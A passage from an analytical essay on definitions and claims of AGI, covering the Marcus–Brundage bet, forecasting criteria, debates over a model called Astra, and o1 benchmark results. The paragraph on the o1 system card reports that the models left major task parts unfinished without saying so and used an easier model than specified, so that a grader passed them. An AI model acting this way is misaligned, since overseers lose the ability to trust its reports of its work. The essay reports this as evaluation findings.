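7. Write Pulitzer-calibre books, both fiction and non-fiction.
8. Write Oscar-calibre screenplays.
9. Make paradigm-shifting, Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries.
10. Translate proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check.

The AI must produce the books, screenplays and discoveries with little or no human involvement. Ten separate systems would not count, but developers may adapt a system to a task using up to roughly $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work. A mutually agreed panel of judges will decide whether the tasks are feasible within those limits, even if nobody has attempted one of them by the deadline. The two men softened the proof task after a mathematician raised concerns. The system must now translate all 20 papers, but only papers whose proofs rest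 on results that are in formal libraries or can be connected to them with limited further reading.

Marcus and Brundage expect ordinary adults to manage the first four tasks and experts the next two. The last four are at the limit of what the most proficient people can do. A system that matched both ordinary adults and experts would complete six tasks and need two from the hardest group to reach eight, so hardly any human being could pass this test. One reader commented that tasks 7 to 9 go well beyond AGI, and Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* makes the same objection.

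This makes the test a poor definition of AGI, but the two men did not offer it as one. They agreed that eight successes would be strong evidence of generality, which leaves open what fewer than eight would show. *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (Roytburg, 2026) blurs this distinction. The Fortune article presents the list as a way to make the "well-educated adult" definition concrete, and includes writing an Oscar-calibre screenplay among the things such an adult can do. But the list is ten months older than that definition, and the two men considered the screenplay a feat for the most gifted people. The economist Basil Halperin told Roytburg that by that standard AI has "absolutely" not achieved AGI. His example was the much simpler task of moving his iTunes playlists to Spotify, which GPT-5.6 managed only after he had supervised it for three hours. The example is good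 evidence of a reliability problem, but it does not concern Astra.

The bet is still open. When OpenAI launched Astra, Marcus wrote that as far as he knew no AI had succeeded at any of the ten tasks, according to text reproduced in gleem's *On Progress Toward AGI*, a Physics Forums thread. On 6 September he estimated that Astra might manage one or two, as Diario TI's *Jensen Huang afirma que Astra de OpenAI marca la llegada* reports. He is a party to the bet, and the judges may be more generous, particularly since they have to consider what a well-funded team could achieve as well as what someone has already shown. In January 2025, 54 forecasters answering *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*, a question on the forecasting website Metaculus, collectively gave Marcus an 83% chance of winning. That was long before Astra existed, so the figure is a poor guide to the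 chances now.

### Two forecasting questions

The same website has two older questions about AGI, on when someone will announce the first "weakly general AI" and the first "general AI system". Each question comes with resolution criteria, written before the release of ChatGPT, that define what would count. Each set of criteria has four conditions, and one integrated system has to meet all four and be able to explain what it is doing.

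The site does not mark when each condition is met, so the last column below is a judgement based on what developers have publicly shown.

| Question | Condition | Likely status in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Weakly general AI | Pass a Turing test of the kind that would have won the silver award in the Loebner Prize, a former chatbot contest | Unclear without a formal test |
| Weakly general AI | Score at least 90% on Winogrande or a similar test of what ambiguous words in a sentence refer to | Probably met |
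| Weakly general AI | Reach the 75th percentile in SAT mathematics from images of the pages, with fewer than ten SAT exams in the training data | Score within reach; limit on training data probably unmet |
| Weakly general AI | Explore all 24 rooms of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play | Probably unmet |
| First general AI system | Pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, and judges who try to expose the machine | Probably unmet |
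| First general AI system | Assemble a detailed model car from written instructions, using robotic hardware | Probably unmet |
| First general AI system | Average at least 90% on MMLU, a test of 57 subjects, with no subject below 75% | Average probably met; minimum unclear |
| First general AI system | Solve at least 90% of the interview-level problems in APPS, a programming benchmark, at the first attempt | Unclear |

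Both questions were still open in July 2026. The condition on SAT mathematics shows how fixed wording can go out of date. o1 solved most of the problems in a much harder mathematics contest, so a current model should have no trouble with the SAT. But companies now train models on a large part of the web, which contains far more than ten SAT exams, and outsiders can't inspect the data. A model could have the mathematical ability the condition was meant to detect and still fail the condition because its training data included too many SAT exams.

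The model car task also requires a robot. Hendrycks and colleagues left manual skill out of their definition, and Marcus and Brundage excluded physical tasks so that their bet would not depend on unpredictable advances in hardware. A system could satisfy both proposals and still not count as the first general AI system, only because no suitable robot was available. Forecasts for that question are therefore partly forecasts about robotics, and people who quote them as predictions about machine intelligence should allow for that.

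### Passing without the property

Each of these criteria is clearer than the word "AGI", but a system can meet one without having the general ability it was meant to show, as Deep Blue did with chess. Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, argues that the problem remains even when a system does well on many benchmarks at once. For example, a model that had read enough guides to *Montezuma's Revenge*, a game from 1984, could navigate it with little of the exploration that made it a hard test of learning.

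Fixing a test in advance makes this more likely, because developers then know what to aim at. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that companies sometimes train on material very similar to the test, and they advise evaluators to rephrase the questions. A company can also run a test repeatedly with different prompts, software or amounts of computation and publish the best result. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, suspect that this practice, known as "benchmaxxing", explains OpenAI's shifting figures for Astra. OpenAI seems to have changed one of those figures for a fairly innocent reason, replacing one genuine result with a better one. A draft of the announcement gave the ARC-AGI-3 score as 98.6%, which matches ARC Prize's result for maximum effort, and the published version gave 99.9%, which matches its result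 for high effort. But readers who see only the best of several runs will still overestimate how well the model typically does.

The available defences all make the test less fixed. ARC Prize replaces a benchmark once models have mastered it, Hendrycks and colleagues let graders use newer tests, and Marcus and Brundage let judges decide. Another option is to keep the test unchanged and compare its result with performance on unrelated work. That comparison gave mixed results for Astra. Live Science reports that in the same month as its near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3, Astra ranked well below its predecessor on GDPval-AA v2, a benchmark of workplace tasks from 44 occupations.

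## The view that AGI already exists, and the view that the word should be dropped

If no single test can establish that a system is AGI, there may be no point in waiting for one. Some people have concluded that AGI already exists, and others that researchers and companies should stop organising their work around it. Both groups doubt that anyone will ever see a clear point at which a new machine becomes AGI, but they disagree about whether to keep using the word.

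### Breadth as the mark of AGI

Agüera y Arcas and Norvig made the fullest case that AGI already exists in *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* (2023). They argued that models such as ChatGPT, Bard and Claude had achieved the most important parts of AGI, and predicted that people would recognise these models decades later as its first true examples.

Agüera y Arcas and Norvig start from the word "general". A narrow system performs only the task, or fixed set of tasks, that its engineers built it for. MYCIN, a Stanford program of the 1970s, diagnosed bacterial infections and recommended treatments, and did nothing else. In their view, training one network on several tasks does not make it general, because engineers still choose the tasks. A language model can attempt a task its builders did not have in mind, if the user can describe it in words or show a few examples. They consider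 this ability, known as in-context learning, especially important. They also point to the range of topics, tasks and languages the models could handle, and to the kinds of data the models could accept as input.

So they do draw a line between narrow and general systems, but they think AI has already crossed it. They expect gradual improvement from here on, which they would record on a scorecard with many dimensions instead of giving a yes-or-no verdict. They admit that the models of 2023 invented citations and got simple sums wrong, but they regard these as flaws in a general system. They think that removing every flaw, including those people share, would amount to building a superintelligence. They compare the models to ENIAC, a 1945 computer that was slow and unreliable by later standards. People now call it the first general-purpose electronic computer because of the variety of programs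 it could run.

The essay also explains why gradual progress can look like a sudden breakthrough. Suppose a model gets each digit of a five-digit answer right half the time. If its errors are independent, it gets the whole answer right about 3% of the time. At 90% per digit it gets 59% of answers right, and at 98% it gets 90%. Someone who gives no partial credit will therefore see a leap in ability, even if the model's accuracy per digit has improved steadily.

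Like Morris and colleagues, Agüera y Arcas and Norvig judge a system by what it can do and leave out consciousness, because no discovery about it would change how well the system performs. Some critics hold that AGI must reason with explicit symbols. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig reply that passing a well-made test should be enough, and that if it isn't, the test needs improving.

The ENIAC comparison is weaker than it looks because a language model's design doesn't guarantee that it can do whatever a user describes. When a model fails, it may lack the ability altogether. ENIAC was guaranteed by design to carry out a wide range of programs, so its successors mainly had to be faster, larger and more reliable.

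Agüera y Arcas and Norvig also wrote that frontier models could perform "competently" at almost any information task that people can do, put into words and score. Morris and colleagues rated that year's chatbots much lower, which counts against this claim. The claim of breadth, that users could ask the models to attempt almost anything, still stands, but it is enough for AGI only if the word implies no standard of performance.

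In *Reports of the birth of AGI are greatly exaggerated*, Marcus (2023) placed Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's essay in a long tradition of premature excitement. His example was the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, who apparently thought in the 1960s that computer vision could be solved in a single summer. The comparison is not quite fair, because Minsky misjudged how hard a problem was, while Agüera y Arcas and Norvig were describing models that anyone could try.

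In September 2026, Agüera y Arcas still held that AGI already exists. "We got AGI when we started to have language," he told Musser. He suggests that language is an "AGI-complete" task, because a model has to learn a good deal about the world as well as grammar to predict the next word well. In people, brain damage can take away speech but leave the ability to do mathematics or play chess. Agüera y Arcas says that language and reasoning are harder to separate in a language model. He may be right, but current models are fluent in language and still weaker at some other tasks.

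Four scholars at the University of California San Diego have since argued in *Nature* that AGI has arrived, Erika Johnson reports for the university. Marcus and two colleagues replied that people who make such claims mistake high benchmark scores for real-world flexibility. This is a weaker objection to Agüera y Arcas and Norvig, who had themselves warned that a model can pass a law or medical exam without being qualified to practise.

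### Claims for o1 and o3

Vahid Kazemi, an OpenAI employee, said in December 2024 that o1 made the arrival of AGI "even more clear". *Have We Achieved General AI* (2024), a blog post written in reply, reproduces his statement. Unlike most people who say AGI has arrived, Kazemi gave a definition. He conceded that what OpenAI had built was not "better than any human at any task", but thought it was "better than most humans at most tasks".

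A system could meet that standard without matching any professional at their own work. If ten people each practised a different profession, and a system ranked second only to the professional in each, it would be better than nine of the ten people at every task and would easily satisfy Kazemi's definition. But anyone who needed an accountant or a translator would still get better work from the professional, so the system would fail the Charter's test, if the Charter means outperforming the people who do the work.

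Kazemi also gave no list of tasks. Most people lack the training to answer most of the questions in university textbooks, so o1 may well have done better than them on those. If the list includes learning a new job over several months or running a project with other people, o1 could hardly begin those tasks. He also argued that the scientific method is itself a recipe (observe, hypothesise, verify) and that there is nothing a machine can't learn from examples. Even if some future model could learn anything this way, that is little evidence of what o1 had learned.

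The blog post's author finds the claim somewhat reasonable under Kazemi's definition, but prefers to call language models multi-purpose narrow AI. One reason he gives is that models depend on human work, since an image generator learns its patterns from artists. But human artists also learn from other artists, and Agüera y Arcas and Norvig would say that this objection concerns how the system acquired its ability. His better reason, which testers can check, is that the models are brittle and fail easily on unfamiliar inputs.

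A few months later OpenAI released o3, which could search the web and use other tools in the middle of its chain of thought. The economist Tyler Cowen said that if you know AGI when you see it, he had seen it. This test relies on recognition rather than a definition. Cowen had earlier written, in a passage that Siegler reproduces, that he didn't think the concept was "especially well-defined", and had asked whether a machine could dribble a basketball. Recognition works well when observers agree about the examples, as they do with faces or furniture, but experienced users of o3 disagreed. Ethan Mollick, who also writes about AI, settled on "jagged AGI".

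### OpenAI and Nvidia on Astra

Brockman changed his estimate within about half a year. In the spring of 2026 he told an interviewer that he was "basically 70 to 80% there" on AGI, according to R&D World. He expected that within a couple of years AI would be able to do almost any intellectual task that people do on a computer, though it would still be jagged. At the briefing for Astra in September he told reporters, "For me personally, I do think we're there", according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived*. He saw Astra's ability to operate a computer as a possible start of the AGI era (Fortune, 2026). He also said that AGI had come in bits and pieces, not in one big moment as he had once predicted.

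Brockman came closest to offering a criterion in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch. The interviewer suggested that AGI might require a model that keeps learning after training. Brockman answered that the real question is whether a system can learn from its users and adapt to their needs. He did not think it mattered whether the system does this by changing its weights, the numbers set during training, or by writing itself notes. Researchers could test this, for example by checking whether a model serves the same user better in its second month than in its first, but Brockman cited no such result. He then said that the previous model, Astra or the next one would probably cross "most people's AGI threshold", which is a forecast about public opinion and does not define the threshold.

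Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* points out that OpenAI, unlike its president, Brockman, made no formal claim of AGI in its launch materials. Days before the launch, Altman had called AGI "a very poorly defined term" and an "irrelevant marketing term", a remark also reported in Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026). He and Brockman partly agree, however. Brockman also calls AGI a "blurry thing", and Siegler observes that both men have suggested people may look back on this period as the time it arrived. A poorly defined word can still apply to something, but if Altman is right that the term is irrelevant, customers learn very little about what they are buying from Brockman's "Welcome to the AGI era".

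Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, announced AGI twice in 2026. In March he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that AI had achieved it. He had in mind an agent that creates an app briefly worth a billion dollars before the app "kind of dies away", and he put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at zero. On 6 September he wrote that "AGI has arrived" with OpenAI's model Astra, but gave no definition. TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs* (2026) notes that he praised OpenAI for training Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia chips and mentioned that 400,000 more would soon come online. His commercial interest is a good reason not to treat his announcement as independent evidence, though it doesn't make him wrong.

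Marcus replied within hours that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions" and was attempting "a takeover of a scientific question by corporate fiat". Forrester, which quotes the exchange, accuses Marcus of moving the goalposts. He had helped write the definition that Hendrycks and colleagues published, but he answered Huang with the much harder tasks from his bet with Brundage. The bet predates the definition, so he did not invent a new standard for Astra, but it would have been fairer to ask how Astra scored on the definition.

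### Astra against the proposed tests

The AGI Society, which represents researchers in the field, tried to supply what the two executives had left out. On 10 September it assessed Astra against tests that researchers had proposed over the years. The table shows some of the results it collected from OpenAI, apart from those on ARC-AGI-3.

| Benchmark | What the model has to do | Astra's score |
|---|---|---|
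| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Solve research-level mathematics problems | 97.6% |
| OSWorld 2.0 | Operate a computer | 72.6% |
| Agents' Last Exam | Complete realistic office tasks | 59.3% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Complete technical tasks by typing commands | 57.9% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | Answer expert questions in many subjects | 57.2% |
| AutomationBench | Automate a workflow with several steps | 41.4% |

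The benchmarks differ in difficulty, so a higher score on one does not prove greater ability. Without human workers' scores on the same tasks, even a score of 41.4% does not show that people would do better. The scores also do not show that Astra outperforms people at most paid work, which the Charter requires of AGI.

Many of the older proposals require a machine to have a body or do a job. In Steve Wozniak's coffee test, a robot must make coffee in a house it has never seen, and in Nils Nilsson's employment test, a machine must do the work people are paid for. The society found that nobody had directly evaluated Astra on several of the dimensions researchers have proposed, and for Turing's test it had to rely on evidence from earlier GPT models. The public evidence therefore covers only part of what researchers have meant by AGI. The comparison does not show that Astra falls short of AGI,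 since Astra may have abilities that nobody has tested.

The society also warns against adding together the achievements of separate systems. Within days of the two announcements, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. OpenAI says that a more capable internal model produced the proof, and that Astra only put it into a form a computer can check and verified it. On that account, counting the proof as Astra's achievement would credit it with another model's work.

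Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales AI Institute, told Information Age that he would be amazed if Astra had matched all human cognitive capabilities. He offered to eat his hat if nobody found something trivial that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. Such a failure would count against calling Astra AGI only under a definition that requires all human cognitive capabilities, as Hassabis's does, so Walsh and Brockman could both be right by their own standards.

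Goertzel's comment that Astra did nothing he couldn't do himself also counts against Astra only when combined with his complaint that it lacks a creative spark. A system that could do everything Goertzel can, and nothing more, would be AGI by almost any definition.

Rebecca Johnson, an expert on AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, told the same magazine that Astra has not achieved AGI because there is no sufficiently stable definition to judge it against. But the lack of a definition would mean that nobody can tell whether Astra has achieved AGI, not that it hasn't, which raises the question of why anyone needs to know.

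### The argument that AGI is not a milestone

Narayanan and Kapoor wrote *AGI is not a milestone* after OpenAI released o3. They didn't think it was crazy to call o3 AGI, but thought this revealed more about the term than about the model.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AGI will not be as obvious a milestone as the first nuclear weapons, or have effects as immediate, though many people expect both. An explosion left no doubt that the Manhattan Project had succeeded, and the use of the bomb helped bring a quick end to the Second World War.

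To show why nobody will observe AGI's arrival, they imagine a system built like o3 but far more competent. It always finds the right web page, and it can download and run any program it needs. When asked to play chess, it downloads a chess engine and plays at a superhuman level. But it can't learn a new skill from experience unless its developers retrain it, and it would probably fail badly at many real-world tasks. The system would satisfy some definitions of AGI and not others, and no single improvement leading to it would be especially significant.

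Narayanan and Kapoor base their argument about effects on the history of earlier technologies. Electricity and computing took decades to raise productivity, because companies had to develop useful products, train their workers and reorganise, and governments had to change laws. Even in the Industrial Revolution, average growth stayed below 3% a year, so an economy took more than 23 years to double. When machines make a task cheap, it loses economic value, and workers move to tasks that machines can't yet do. A system that could do most of today's valuable work might therefore cause less sudden unemployment than the Charter definition suggests. They apply similar reasoning to the rivalry between the United States and China, arguing that knowledge of how to build AI spreads too quickly for the first country to keep its lead.

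They argue that definitions multiply because people care about AGI for its expected effects but have to define it by a system's properties. The same system can have very different effects depending on where people deploy it and how much power they give it. Nobody can know on the day of release whether a model will transform the economy, so the label would be justified only in retrospect. On this view, a company's declaration that it has built AGI gives businesses, developers and policymakers no reason to act differently.

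Huang's announcement in September 2026 was a small test of that prediction. Roytburg reported that investors did not care about it, and Siegler wrote that nothing would change overnight. Narayanan and Kapoor would expect this, though investors may simply have disbelieved Huang or already priced in rapid progress. People can also agree to make a declaration of AGI matter, as OpenAI and Microsoft did when they gave AGI legal consequences in their contract.

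Business Standard reports that OpenAI's Astra was the first model to cross the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity in the company's safety framework. OpenAI says Astra can find unknown vulnerabilities in well-defended systems and build ways to exploit them largely by itself. The company therefore limited the model's most dangerous capabilities to a small group of vetted users. This shows that crossing a capability threshold can require action before a technology has spread through the economy. It also supports Narayanan and Kapoor's narrower claim, because OpenAI could impose the restriction without deciding whether Astra was AGI.

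### The argument against AGI as a research goal

In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers should not aim for AGI. They describe six "traps" that make it harder to choose good goals, and claim that talk of AGI makes each of them worse.

The most familiar trap is the illusion of consensus, in which researchers, companies and the public can suppose they share an aim because they use the same term. A vague aim also encourages bad science, because it is hard to say what result would count against a claim about it. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues give the example of researchers who described a model's ability to link objects with their wider visual context as evidence of "imagination", without asking whether it resembled the human faculty. They also complain that researchers often explore without a clear hypothesis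 and then present their findings as if they had set out to confirm them. When the hypothesis is about AGI, readers can't easily tell what the experiment was supposed to confirm.

Some of their other reasons concern who chooses the goal and why. A definition of intelligence always involves a judgement about which abilities are worth having, but people often present it as purely technical. The Charter's emphasis on economic value is one such judgement, and Rebecca Johnson objects that it neglects care, responsibility and ethical judgement. Money, fashion and luck can also favour a goal that has little merit. For decades, researchers neglected deep learning, the approach behind today's language models, while industry invested heavily in expert systems, which are programs built from hand-written rules. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues worry that a field devoted to AGI could make the same kind of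 mistake. They even doubt Chollet's ARC benchmarks, which were meant to encourage new approaches but may instead lead companies to compete for high scores.

They call another trap "generality debt", after the "technical debt" that programmers build up by taking shortcuts they will have to fix later. A developer who promises a general system can put off deciding what it is for, who will use it and how to test it. The promise is even vaguer because the literature uses "generality" in at least eight senses, and most papers that rely on the idea don't define it. The last trap is exclusion, which means that too few kinds of people have a say in what AI research is for.

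Blili-Hamelin and colleagues recommend that researchers set specific goals, pursue many of them by different methods, and involve more disciplines and communities in choosing them. Marcus similarly told an audience at the Royal Society that AGI might not be the right goal for now, R&D World reports. Biologists all over the world use his favourite AI system, AlphaFold 3, which only predicts the structure of biological molecules.

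Blili-Hamelin and colleagues do not quite argue for dropping the word. They accept that contested concepts can be valuable, citing the argument that disagreement about "privacy" lets the concept adapt to new technology and social conditions. But they reject using a contested concept as the single goal of a whole field. They support the claim that AGI makes things worse mainly with examples and reasoning, and some of the problems they describe are also common in AI research unrelated to AGI. If the field needs a unifying goal, they suggest "supporting and benefiting human beings". Few people would oppose that goal, but it gives researchers even less guidance than AGI does.

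### What a vague goal can do

The history of AI offers some support for keeping a vague goal. Goertzel told Musser that in the 1990s, anyone who talked about building real thinking machines was taken for "a nutcase". The term AGI gave people who wanted to build such machines a shared name for their goal before they could define it exactly.

Brockman gives a more specific example in Stratechery's interview. As a student he had read Turing's proposal for a "child machine" that would learn from a teacher instead of following a programmer's rules. When he asked his professors at Harvard about AI research, they showed him language programs built largely on hand-coded grammar, and he decided this approach would never scale to AGI. He had no precise definition, but his idea of AGI was clear enough for him to rule out a method, and the later success of language models suggests he was right.

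The same interview also illustrates what worries Blili-Hamelin and colleagues. Brockman says that OpenAI wants to build "one AGI, one system", and that it cancelled its video generator, Sora, to concentrate its efforts, though scarce computing power was also part of the reason. When several of the richest companies pursue the same kind of general system, promising work on other approaches can go without money or computers, as deep learning once did.

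Morris and colleagues defend the concept because it is tied to people's goals for AI, their predictions about it and the risks they fear. Policymakers especially need such a concept. If people can recognise transformative AI only in retrospect, as Narayanan and Kapoor believe, a government that waits for proof will act too late. A rough idea of a system that can do most human cognitive work is enough to start planning for unemployment or the loss of human control, but a law that imposes duties on particular companies needs a more precise definition, because otherwise each company could choose the one that suited it.

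### Automated AI research as a threshold

The most serious objection to the view that no threshold matters is that AI may take over AI research. Narayanan and Kapoor expect slow effects because a new technology has to spread through thousands of organisations. An AI company that uses its own model to develop the next one avoids most of that delay, because it has no customers to persuade and its staff already understand the technology. If each model helped build a better one sooner, AI could improve much faster than the rest of the economy could adopt it.

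There are early signs of this at OpenAI. Siegler quotes one of its researchers, Aidan Clark, as saying that Astra was the company's first release in which earlier models played a significant role in supervising the training. Siegler thinks that such work, if it accelerates, is arguably far more important than any declaration of AGI. Brockman told Stratechery that OpenAI had also used a model to improve the design of its own chip, Jalapeño. With a month left before a deadline, the engineers let the model keep improving the design instead of stopping to understand the changes it had already made. They could do this because they had a way to verify that the design was correct. When they examined the changes later, they found several from their own list that they would never have had time for.

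These are the company's own accounts, and helping with research is far from doing all of it. Automation also speeds up only the part of the work it replaces. Suppose a year of progress consists of six months of thinking and programming and six months of waiting for computers to finish training runs. An AI that did all the thinking and programming instantly would cut the year to six months. To cut it further, the AI would have to get the same results from less computing. Brockman describes OpenAI as badly short of computing power, so the limit is real, though a better chip would loosen it.

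If such a threshold exists, it concerns a fairly specific ability that researchers could describe without using the word AGI. They could measure how much of the work of building a new model an AI does without human help, and how much sooner the model is ready as a result. An AI could do well on both measures and still fail at one of Walsh's tasks for an eight-year-old. A government that waits to act until experts agree that AGI has arrived might therefore miss the threshold.

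## Whether o1 solved problems at a human level

Altman cited no test results when he told developers that o1 had "clearly" reached OpenAI level 2, although OpenAI had published many less than three weeks earlier. Independent researchers were also testing the model by then, but most had access only to o1-preview because OpenAI did not release the full o1 until 5 December 2024. The two models got very different scores on some tests, so a result for one is often a poor guide to the other.

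Level 2 is a comparison with people, so a model's score is direct evidence for it only if people have answered the same questions. OpenAI and the makers of SimpleBench recruited people to answer theirs. The researchers who tested o1-preview on planning, ciphers and school arithmetic published no human scores alongside the model's, so their results show how the model went wrong but not whether people would have done better.

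### Exams on which o1 rivalled specialists

GPQA Diamond is a benchmark of difficult questions in biology, chemistry and physics. OpenAI recruited experts with doctorates to answer them, and announced that o1 was the first model to outscore such experts. The experts scored just under 70%, according to Human Progress's *In awe scientists impressed by latest ChatGPT model o1*, which reproduces press coverage of the launch.

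| Test | o1-preview | o1 | Human comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond, one attempt per question | 73.3% | 77.3% | Just under 70%, from experts with doctorates |
| GPQA Diamond, most common of 64 answers | 78.3% | 78.0% | The same experts |
| Codeforces programming contests | 62nd percentile | 89th percentile | People who enter the contests |
| AIME, one attempt per problem | 44.6% | 74.4% | No average given |

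OpenAI's announcement does not say how many experts took part, how long they had, whether they could look things up, or whether each stayed within their own field. These details matter because the longer wording of level 2 compares the model with a person who has a doctorate and no tools. The benchmark also has only 198 questions, so chance could shift a score by about three points, which is roughly o1-preview's lead with one attempt per question.

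The full o1 had a larger lead, but much of it came from physics. With one attempt per question, it scored 92.8% in physics, 69.2% in biology and 64.7% in chemistry. OpenAI didn't publish the experts' scores by subject, so outsiders can't tell whether o1 beat the chemists at chemistry. OpenAI cautioned that o1 was better than a person with a doctorate only at some problems such a person would be expected to solve, and not more capable overall.

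OpenAI simulated contests from Codeforces, a competitive programming website, under rules close to the real ones and allowed ten submissions per problem. The percentiles rank each model among people who enter these contests. Most adults can't program, and many professional programmers never compete, so even o1-preview's 62nd percentile is far above what a typical adult could achieve. But the problems are short and self-contained, and a computer can check the answers, which makes them unusually well suited to reinforcement learning.

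OpenAI also trained a version of o1 further on programming, and the results of this specialised model should not count as o1's. It reached the 93rd percentile on Codeforces and the 49th percentile in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a contest for school students. In the Olympiad, it wrote many candidate programs for each problem and used a selection procedure to choose the 50 it submitted. It scored 213 points, but would have averaged only 156 if OpenAI had chosen the submissions at random.

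The comparison with people is weakest for the AIME mathematics contest. OpenAI reported that o1 would have placed among the top 500 students in the United States, but that rank is based on the score o1 reached with 1,000 attempts at each problem, whereas a student submits one set of answers. With one attempt per problem, o1 averaged 11.1 out of 15, and OpenAI gave no national rank for that score.

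The o1 system card, OpenAI's safety report on the model, describes weaker results on longer practical tasks, such as setting up a server to run another AI model. OpenAI found that o1 and o1-preview did well on smaller parts of these tasks, and an automatic grader sometimes passed them on whole tasks. When staff read the attempts that the grader had passed, they found that the models had left major parts unfinished without saying so, and in several cases had used an easier model than the one the task specified. OpenAI therefore did not count them as having passed. A person who solves a problem at work is expected to notice when the solution is incomplete, so these results are relevant to level 2, even though it could be argued that such tasks belong to level 3, where systems take actions.

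### Puzzles on which ordinary people did better

SimpleBench, a benchmark by the presenter of AI Explained, has more than 200 questions about space and time, social situations and trick wording. They require no specialist knowledge. Nine non-specialists averaged 83.7%, and o1-preview scored 41.7%.

The sample of nine people was small, and they answered only some of the questions, as Epoch AI's *SimpleBench* points out. Still, a larger sample would be unlikely to close the 42-point gap. A more serious limitation is that the questions were chosen to be easy for people and hard for the models of the time. A benchmark made up of questions that most people get wrong because of well-known biases would make people look like poor reasoners. SimpleBench is good evidence that o1-preview failed many problems that ordinary adults find easy, but it does not show how often such problems come up outside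 the benchmark.

Understanding AI's *OpenAI just unleashed an alien of extraordinary ability* reported that it was surprisingly difficult to devise puzzles that o1 couldn't solve. The model could tell that 9.9 is larger than 9.11, that three quarters are worth less than a hundred pennies, and that a car full of helium stays on the ground. Earlier models had often failed at questions like these. The AI Explained presenter also had the impression that counterexamples had become hard to find, although o1's training data may have included puzzles that earlier models had failed.

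ARC-AGI-1, the first of Chollet's coloured-grid benchmarks, is designed to avoid that problem by giving every puzzle its own rule. ARC Prize published *OpenAI o1 Results on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) the day after the launch. It gave o1-preview the same prompt it had used for other models.

| Model | 400 public puzzles | Semi-private puzzles | Average minutes per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 21.2% | 18% | 4.2 |
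| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 21% | 14% | 0.3 |
| GPT-4o | 9% | 5% | 0.3 |

o1-preview did much better than GPT-4o but barely beat Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was not a reasoning model and answered far more quickly. ARC Prize's explanation is that o1 had learned patterns of reasoning as well as answers. It could reuse a familiar pattern in a mathematics contest but struggled when a puzzle required a new one. This fits the scores, but it remains a hypothesis because OpenAI has not disclosed what o1 learned from.

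ARC Prize published no human average with these results, but LDJ, a social media user who compiled benchmark scores, put the average person's score at about 75%. Even if this unofficial figure were 20 points too high, people would still be far ahead of o1-preview. ARC-AGI-1 is also an imperfect measure of adapting to new problems, since ARC Prize acknowledges that a program without AI could solve at least half the puzzles by trying enormous numbers of possible rules.

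### Familiar problems in unfamiliar forms

If o1 did well mainly on familiar kinds of problems, its scores should fall when someone rewrites a problem without changing its logic. Three research groups tested this in the weeks after the launch.

Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024), in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, tested o1-preview on 600 problems from Blocksworld, a classic planning task in which a solver rearranges stacks of blocks one block at a time. The problems had three to five blocks each. o1-preview solved 97.8% of them, compared with 62.6% for the best ordinary language model. When the researchers disguised the same problems by renaming the objects and actions, o1-preview's score fell to 52.8%. They also made a version with random strings of letters as names, in case OpenAI had trained the model on the first disguise, and the score fell to 37.3%.

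*Planning in Strawberry Fields* (Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar result for a different kind of problem, about transporting goods. o1-preview solved 94% of 200 ordinary problems and 52% of the disguised ones. Ordinary language models had solved almost none of the disguised Blocksworld problems, so o1-preview could clearly do more than recall solutions. But its ability to plan depended heavily on wording that should have made no difference.

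Valmeekam and colleagues also tested o1-preview on 110 undisguised problems that took at least 20 steps, and it solved only 23.6%. On 100 problems that they had made impossible, it correctly labelled 27% as impossible, gave a full but necessarily wrong plan for 54%, and returned an empty plan for the rest. Some of the failures on long problems may have occurred because OpenAI seemed to have limited how much reasoning o1-preview could do on each one. The comparison with people is also uncertain. A person would find random names confusing too, but could write down what each one meant and then solve the problem as usual.

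In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) tested whether o1 still showed signs of its origins as a predictor of text. One task was to decode a simple cipher that shifts every letter by a fixed number of places. The procedure is the same for every message, but o1-preview correctly decoded 92% of messages when the answer was likely English text and only 47% when it was very unlikely text. It also tended to use more reasoning on the unlikely messages.

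McCoy and colleagues also compared common tasks with rare variants, such as making an acronym from the second letter of each word instead of the first. Earlier models did much worse on the rare variants, but o1-preview scored 100% on first-letter acronyms and 99.9% on second-letter ones. The tasks may have been too easy to reveal a difference, so the researchers made two harder. In one, every word in a list began with "i", and o1-preview was noticeably better at sorting the list in alphabetical order than in reverse.

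These results show that training for reasoning had weakened the influence of text prediction but not removed it. They are weaker evidence that o1-preview was below the human level, because people also find it easier to decode a message that turns into a sensible sentence. They can guess a word from its first few letters.

In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues at Apple (2024) took 100 questions from GSM8K, a popular benchmark of school arithmetic, and generated 50 versions of each with different names and numbers. o1-preview scored 96% on the original questions and 92.7% on the new versions. Most models did worse when the questions included extra relevant conditions, but o1-preview still scored 95.4% with one added condition and 94.0% with two.

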